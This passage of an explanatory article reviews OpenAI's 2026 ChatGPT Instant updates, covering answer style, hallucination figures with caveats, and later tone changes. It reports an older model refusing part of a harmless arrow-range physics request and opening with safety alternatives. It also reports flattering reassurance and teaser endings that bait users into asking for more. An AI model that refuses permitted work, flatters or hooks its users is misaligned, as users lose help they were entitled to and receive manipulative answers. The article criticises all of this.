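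In one of OpenAI's comparisons, the user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics but refused to help hit a real target, and it listed several safe alternatives before giving the formulas. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed, asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind, and calculated a theoretical maximum range of 845 metres. It added that air resistance would reduce this to between 200 and 350 metres.

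This is the same problem as in the sink example. The older model began with a safety limit, which it may well have treated as the most important point, but the user wanted a calculation.

OpenAI's other examples are less flattering to the new model. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them they weren't broken. GPT-5.3 Instant's first sentence also told the user that there was usually nothing wrong with people in this position, and the answer returned to this theme twice, though OpenAI praised it for going straight to the answer. It had nine numbered points, compared with the older model's six.

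OpenAI also gave accuracy figures this time. It tested the model on questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, and on real conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

| Reduction in hallucination rate | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes fields | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations flagged by users | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These are relative reductions, so a 26.8% cut would lower a 10% rate to about 7.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates. It also doesn't name the "prior models" it compares the new model with, so the figures may not describe the improvement over the February version of GPT-5.2 Instant.

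The test on flagged conversations may also favor GPT-5.2 Instant's replacement. If most of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.2 Instant, the test consists mostly of questions that model had already failed. A replacement that was no better overall but made its mistakes on different questions would still do well. OpenAI doesn't specify which models gave the flagged answers. The result for high-stakes fields avoids this problem, unless OpenAI chose those questions in a similar way.

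OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or too literal in some languages, such as Japanese and Korean. Arena's log has no entry for GPT-5.3 Instant in the text ranking, so Arena votes can't show whether people found it more pleasant in English.

### From teaser phrases to GPT-6

On 16 March, 13 days after the launch, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The model's own launch page had included an example, in which it answered the baseball question correctly, then offered to explain why the offseason had felt quiet and hinted that the reason was an interesting signal about the sport's future. An ending like this makes the user ask for something they might want to know, which is close to the opposite of putting the most important information first.

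Later updates continued to work on the same habits.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What OpenAI promised about its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer follow-up questions, less formatting and fewer needless emojis |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, updated | Easier to read and more natural, with fewer that are too long or full of bullet points |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant, updated again | Closer to the user's underlying goal, with less formulaic formatting |
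| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | More focused, with more reliable facts |
| 7 October | GPT-6 | A mix of text, visuals and interactive elements to fit the question |

Several of these faults also appeared in the March examples. The nine-point answer about dating was the kind of response OpenAI set out to shorten in May. GPT-5.3 Instant had also ended a sad poem about a postman's last round with a mailbox emoji.

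None of the release notes in the table includes a measurement of tone. Each describes the new version as better than the last, but OpenAI has published no common test that would show how much the tone changed between the February and October models, or whether some changes cancelled out earlier ones. Users' preferences also differ, and someone who found GPT-5 cold may have liked the reassurance that OpenAI later cut.

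Not everyone got each change immediately. People who reached their usage limit for GPT-5.3 Instant were switched to a smaller model, which until 9 April was GPT-5 Instant Mini, from an older generation. Heavy users on free accounts could therefore notice the tone change partway through the day.

The meaning of "Instant" also changed. In February it was a separate model with its own API name. After OpenAI simplified ChatGPT's menu in June, Instant became the fastest in a list of options that continued with Medium and High. In September OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically moving Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning option, except for safety reasons, so subscribers who wanted more reasoning on a hard question had to select it themselves. By October, all of these options used the same model, GPT-6 Sol, for Plus and Pro subscribers in ordinary chats.

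GPT-6 can start answering while it is still searching, which makes it harder to put the most important information first. If someone asks whether a rail strike will affect their Friday train, ChatGPT might begin with the refund rules and find a few seconds later that the union has called off the strike. OpenAI doesn't explain whether GPT-6 can move a late finding to the top.
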